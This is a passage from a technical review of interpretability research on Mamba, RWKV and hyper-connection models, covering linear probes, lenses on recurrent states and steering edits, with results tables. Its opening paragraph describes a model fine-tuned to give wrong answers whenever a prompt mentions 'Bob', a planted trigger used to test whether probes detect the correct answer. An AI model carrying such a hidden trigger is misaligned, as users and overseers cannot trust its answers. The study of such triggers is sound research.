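The third test used a Mamba model fine-tuned to answer wrongly when a prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". Linear probes fitted on easy "Alice" questions could pick out the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. This is fairly good evidence that the two contexts share a direction for the correct answer, because the probes transferred to prompts where the model's output was wrong.

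In April 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* added results for two smaller models. It applied each model's own unembedding to the activations of every layer and counted how often the correct next word scored highest.

| Type of prompt | Mamba-1.4B, own accuracy | Mamba-1.4B, best layer (of 48) | RWKV-1.6B, own accuracy | RWKV-1.6B, best layer (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 77.0% | 77.0% (layer 46) | 75.0% | 75.0% (layer 22) |
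| Geography | 49.0% | 50.5% (layer 35) | 50.5% | 71.0% (layer 21) |
| Analogies | 55.0% | 55.0% (layer 46) | 67.0% | 67.0% (layer 22) |
| Word forms and opposites | 51.5% | 51.5% (layer 46) | 54.5% | 54.5% (layer 22) |

The correct words were unreadable for the first 70–80% of the layers and then emerged quickly, as they do in transformers. The geography result for RWKV is odd because layer 21 was right far more often than the model's final output. The last layers must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

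These figures only cover reading information from activations, since the study left steering in Mamba and RWKV for later work. Accurate probes do not guarantee that steering will work. In the study's tests on Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, trained probes classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect.

Later work on steering state-space models, the class that includes Mamba, doesn't fill this gap. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 8.27% over seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, the method multiplied 435 of one layer's 768 activation components by 5 and another 155 by 2. This rescales existing activations and adds no concept direction, so it is weak evidence about whether these models encode concepts as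 directions. The gain is also uncertain. In a comparison of layers on an instruction-following benchmark, steering the paper's chosen layer gave 72.5% accuracy, the same as no steering.

### Different shapes, similar concepts

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B with two transformers of matching sizes, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a large share of the variation among residual-stream activations, while in the Mamba models the variation was spread much more evenly across directions. Attention is the likely cause, because in Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, the leading direction's share rose after each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed.

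Individual concepts looked much more alike in the two kinds of model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz fitted probes for facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, and limited how many dimensions each probe could use. With the same limit, the probes were about equally accurate on both. Tokens also had similar nearest neighbours at similar depths. This agreement between Pythia and Mamba appeared within about the first 4% of Pythia's training.

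A dominant direction can inflate cosine similarities between activations, as can a single extreme coordinate. Parallelism is less affected, because subtracting one activation from another cancels whatever they share. The study didn't measure parallelism. Its models all had residual streams, linear unembeddings and the same kind of training objective, so the similarity between them fits all three explanations.

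### Reading the state and the stream separately

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is the most informative study here, and it examined three generations of Mamba. To read a layer, Wang and Reid measured how small changes to its residual stream affect the final activations of the current and later tokens. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix converts it to the coordinates of the final layer, where the unembedding can turn it into words. They built a second matrix for the recurrent state in the same way. Neither matrix was fitted to labelled concepts, so a good result can't come from overfitting to the labels.

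They applied these lenses to prompts with a known intermediate step. For example, to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model may first identify Seattle and then answer "Canada". The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a lens ranks the intermediate word near the top of the vocabulary in at least one layer of Mamba-2.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined |
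|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state did better than the residual stream on all six tasks. Shuffling the state's coordinates before applying the lens reduced its scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the size of the state alone can't explain the result. The result is weakest for poetry, where the shuffled state still scored 0.05. In Mamba-1 and the two versions of Mamba-3, the state did better on four or five of the six tasks.

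This is good evidence that linear maps can read concepts from a store outside the residual stream, but it doesn't show that those concepts would stay readable without the stream. The lens uses an average of the later layers' effects, which works well only if those effects are similar across contexts. Residual connections may help make them similar.

The state also kept some concepts readable for longer than the residual stream did. In one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. But for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable only in the residual stream, and the model still answered correctly.

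In a broader test with 80-word lists, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared in the state lens's top five at at least one layer of Mamba-1 towards the end of the list. The average was 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer. The comparison favours Mamba because a transformer can keep earlier words in its stored keys and values, which the lens didn't read.

### Changing the state and the stream

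To test steering, Wang and Reid used the lenses to find a direction for each word. If a is the direction for "Canada" and b the direction for "Brazil", their method changes an activation x to

x + |x·a|(b − a).

The size of the change depends on x, but at a given layer it always points from "Canada" towards "Brazil". Without the absolute value, the change would point the wrong way whenever x·a was negative. The method therefore tests whether a fixed direction can steer the model in many contexts.

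The prompts asked for a member of a category, such as a country. An edit counted as successful if it moved the new word from outside the model's ten most likely next tokens into the top five.

| Model | Trials | Edit the residual stream | Edit the state | Edit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 446 | 93% | 65% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 335 | 87% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 728 | 98% | 91% | 93% |
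| Nemotron 3.5 (Mamba-2 layers and attention) | 621 | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B (transformer) | 399 | 75% | – | – |

The direction of the edit matters. Editing the state by the same amount in random directions succeeded in at most 3% of trials. In Mamba-2, reversing the edit lowered the target word's rank in all 335 trials, while much smaller edits in the correct direction still raised it in 332. The method also matters. An older one that swaps the two concepts' readings succeeded on the state in no more than 7% of trials.

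However, the directions are derived from each layer's effect on output words, so getting a model to output a chosen word is the easiest test of them. Changing a concept that the model then has to use is harder. Wang and Reid replaced the intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, if a question asks for a person's first name, replacing Einstein with Newton should change the answer to "Isaac". State edits produced the requested answer once in Mamba-1, twice in Mamba-2 and 16 times in Mamba-3, compared with once in each model without any edit. The model often output the inserted concept itself.

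The same kind of edit to the residual stream worked no better overall. It succeeded 5, 12 and 0 times in the three Mamba models and twice in Pythia, so the difficulty isn't specific to recurrent states. All of these models are small and answered fewer than a third of the original questions correctly, which limits how much an edit could achieve.

Edits to the residual stream and the state can also interfere with each other. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone redirected 16 of the 90 answers, and editing both redirected none. When the method was used without the absolute value, editing the state alone redirected 12 and editing both redirected 14. Paulo and colleagues found milder interference in 2024. Steering both at once had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and they suggested that steering the stream already changes the state. One advantage of editing the state is that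 a single change persists. When they added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state just before its reply, the model told the whole story in French.

None of this shows that Mamba needs the directions the lens reads. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of them from Mamba-2's state at each token, in 33 of its 64 layers, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model might not use those directions, or it might hold the same information elsewhere. Jiang found that this was common in small networks after such deletions.

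### Why a change to the state can be predictable

The update equation gives a reason to expect steering through the state to be fairly predictable. Suppose a researcher adds a small matrix to one layer's state and keeps the text the same. That layer's keys, values and gates depend on the layers below it, which the edit doesn't affect. At every later token, the layer therefore applies the same transformation to its state and adds the same new term as it would have without the edit. The difference between the edited and unedited states is then just the added matrix, transformed at each step.

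Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, used this argument to predict how an addition to the state would change a token's score. The work concerns Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in some Qwen models. If the added matrix is vwᵀ, the predicted change is approximately

G × (w·q) × (v·u),

where G is the product of the layer's forget gates since the addition, q is the query that reads the state, and u represents the token in the unembedding. With a gate of 0.9 at each token, for example, the effect shrinks to about 35% after ten tokens.

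For eight learned directions in a small Qwen model, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes. Young then used the formula to choose what to write into the recurrent state. After three consecutive writes at triple the normal size, words that had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third. This is some of the clearest evidence that adding a direction to a recurrent state can have a predictable effect.

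The last factor in the formula treats the layer's output as if it went straight to the unembedding. Such a path past the later layers exists only with residual connections, so this result can't show that steering would work without them.

The method also has a narrow range. In 92.4% of cases, Young found that replacing one of the model's own writes with a learned one changed the predictions less than deleting it. The figure was 88.1% for a small Mamba-2. But the formula and the text-generation edits failed on Mamba-2, and replacement did no better than chance in a larger Qwen model. Under 1% of the learned writes reappeared when Young repeated the training with a different random seed.

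### Several residual streams instead of one

Hyper-connections change the residual stream itself. They replace the single running sum with several parallel ones, often four, and the network learns how to read, write and mix them. If the rows of a matrix X are the streams, one layer's update is

X′ = MX + wᵀF(rX).

The weights r combine the streams into one input for the layer, w distributes the layer's output among the streams, and M mixes the existing streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) points out that the update reduces to an ordinary residual connection when there is only one stream.

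According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the large models of that name use a version of this design in which M has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1.

In the following example, the coordinates again stand for royalty and gender. The layer reads half of each stream, computes (0, 1) because the text turns out to be about a woman, and writes this to the second stream. M keeps three-quarters of each stream and adds a quarter of the other.

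| | First stream | Second stream | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | (2, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| After mixing | (1.5, −0.125) | (0.5, −0.375) | (2, −0.5) |
| After adding the layer's output | (1.5, −0.125) | (0.5, 0.625) | (2, 0.5) |

Mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams, because each column of M sums to 1. The sum changes only when a layer adds its output, so it is an ordinary residual stream. We therefore can't use these models to learn what happens without an additive path. In the example, a probe that reads gender from the first stream alone would wrongly classify the text as male, although the second stream and the sum both indicate female.

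### What the separate streams hold

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (March 2026) published a causal analysis of a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired most of the damage (81% and 75%), so each could largely replace the other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%, even though the two had similar activations. A researcher who chose a stream because it resembled the others could therefore pick one that the model uses less.

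The role of each stream varies between models. Alimaskina and colleagues found that one stream dominated in small models. They split the activations into sparse features, each with its own direction, and from the fifth layer on, most of these features belonged to the same stream. This method assumes that activations are sums of directions, so it shows which stream the features belong to but doesn't test whether they are linear.

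DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model with four residual streams, has no single dominant stream. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that a typical layer uses about two of the four, and that the main ones change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source of input at 32 of the 44 places where the first half of the network reads from the streams. In the second half, streams 2 and 3 were the main source at 36 of 42. The average cosine similarity between streams was 0.40, so they weren't copies of each other. A steering vector added only to stream 0 might therefore miss many later layers.

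The mixing could in principle damage linear structure more seriously, because M can vary from token to token. Gender might then be spread across the streams in different proportions in different contexts, so its direction would no longer be constant. This effect seems minor in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing each mixing matrix in the first half of the network with its average over many texts raised perplexity by only 0.2%, while removing the mixing there raised it by 41%. In the second half, even removing the mixing raised perplexity by just 1.9%. The mixing is thus close to a fixed linear map, which keeps parallel steps parallel.

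### A new place to probe, or no linear code at all?

If a probe fails on a new architecture, the concept may be represented elsewhere in the model. When Mamba-2 read "its northern border", for example, checking only the residual stream would have suggested that the model no longer represented Seattle, but Seattle still ranked first in the recurrent state. With hyper-connections, a single probe can be fitted to all the streams concatenated. It can match any linear probe on one stream by giving the others zero weight, and any linear probe on their sum by giving every stream the same weights. With four streams, it has four times as many weights as a single-stream probe, so it needs more labelled examples.

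To steer the model, a researcher also has to choose whether to add a vector to every stream or only to those that the next few layers read. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) shows how to start by applying the unembedding to each stream separately, then deleting streams to see which ones affect the output.

Losing linear structure would be a different problem, and refitting a linear probe wouldn't solve it. A nonlinear probe could recover the concept, but linear probes would fail everywhere the model might store it, as happened for whole sequences in the small recurrent networks with an onion code. Nobody has reported this for a concept in Mamba or RWKV, but Wang and Reid used only linear lenses on the state, so they couldn't have detected it. In their studies of hyper-connections, Peng, Alimaskina, Zhao and their colleagues measured how models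 use the streams but didn't test probes or steering vectors for named concepts. Researchers could run that test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is publicly available.
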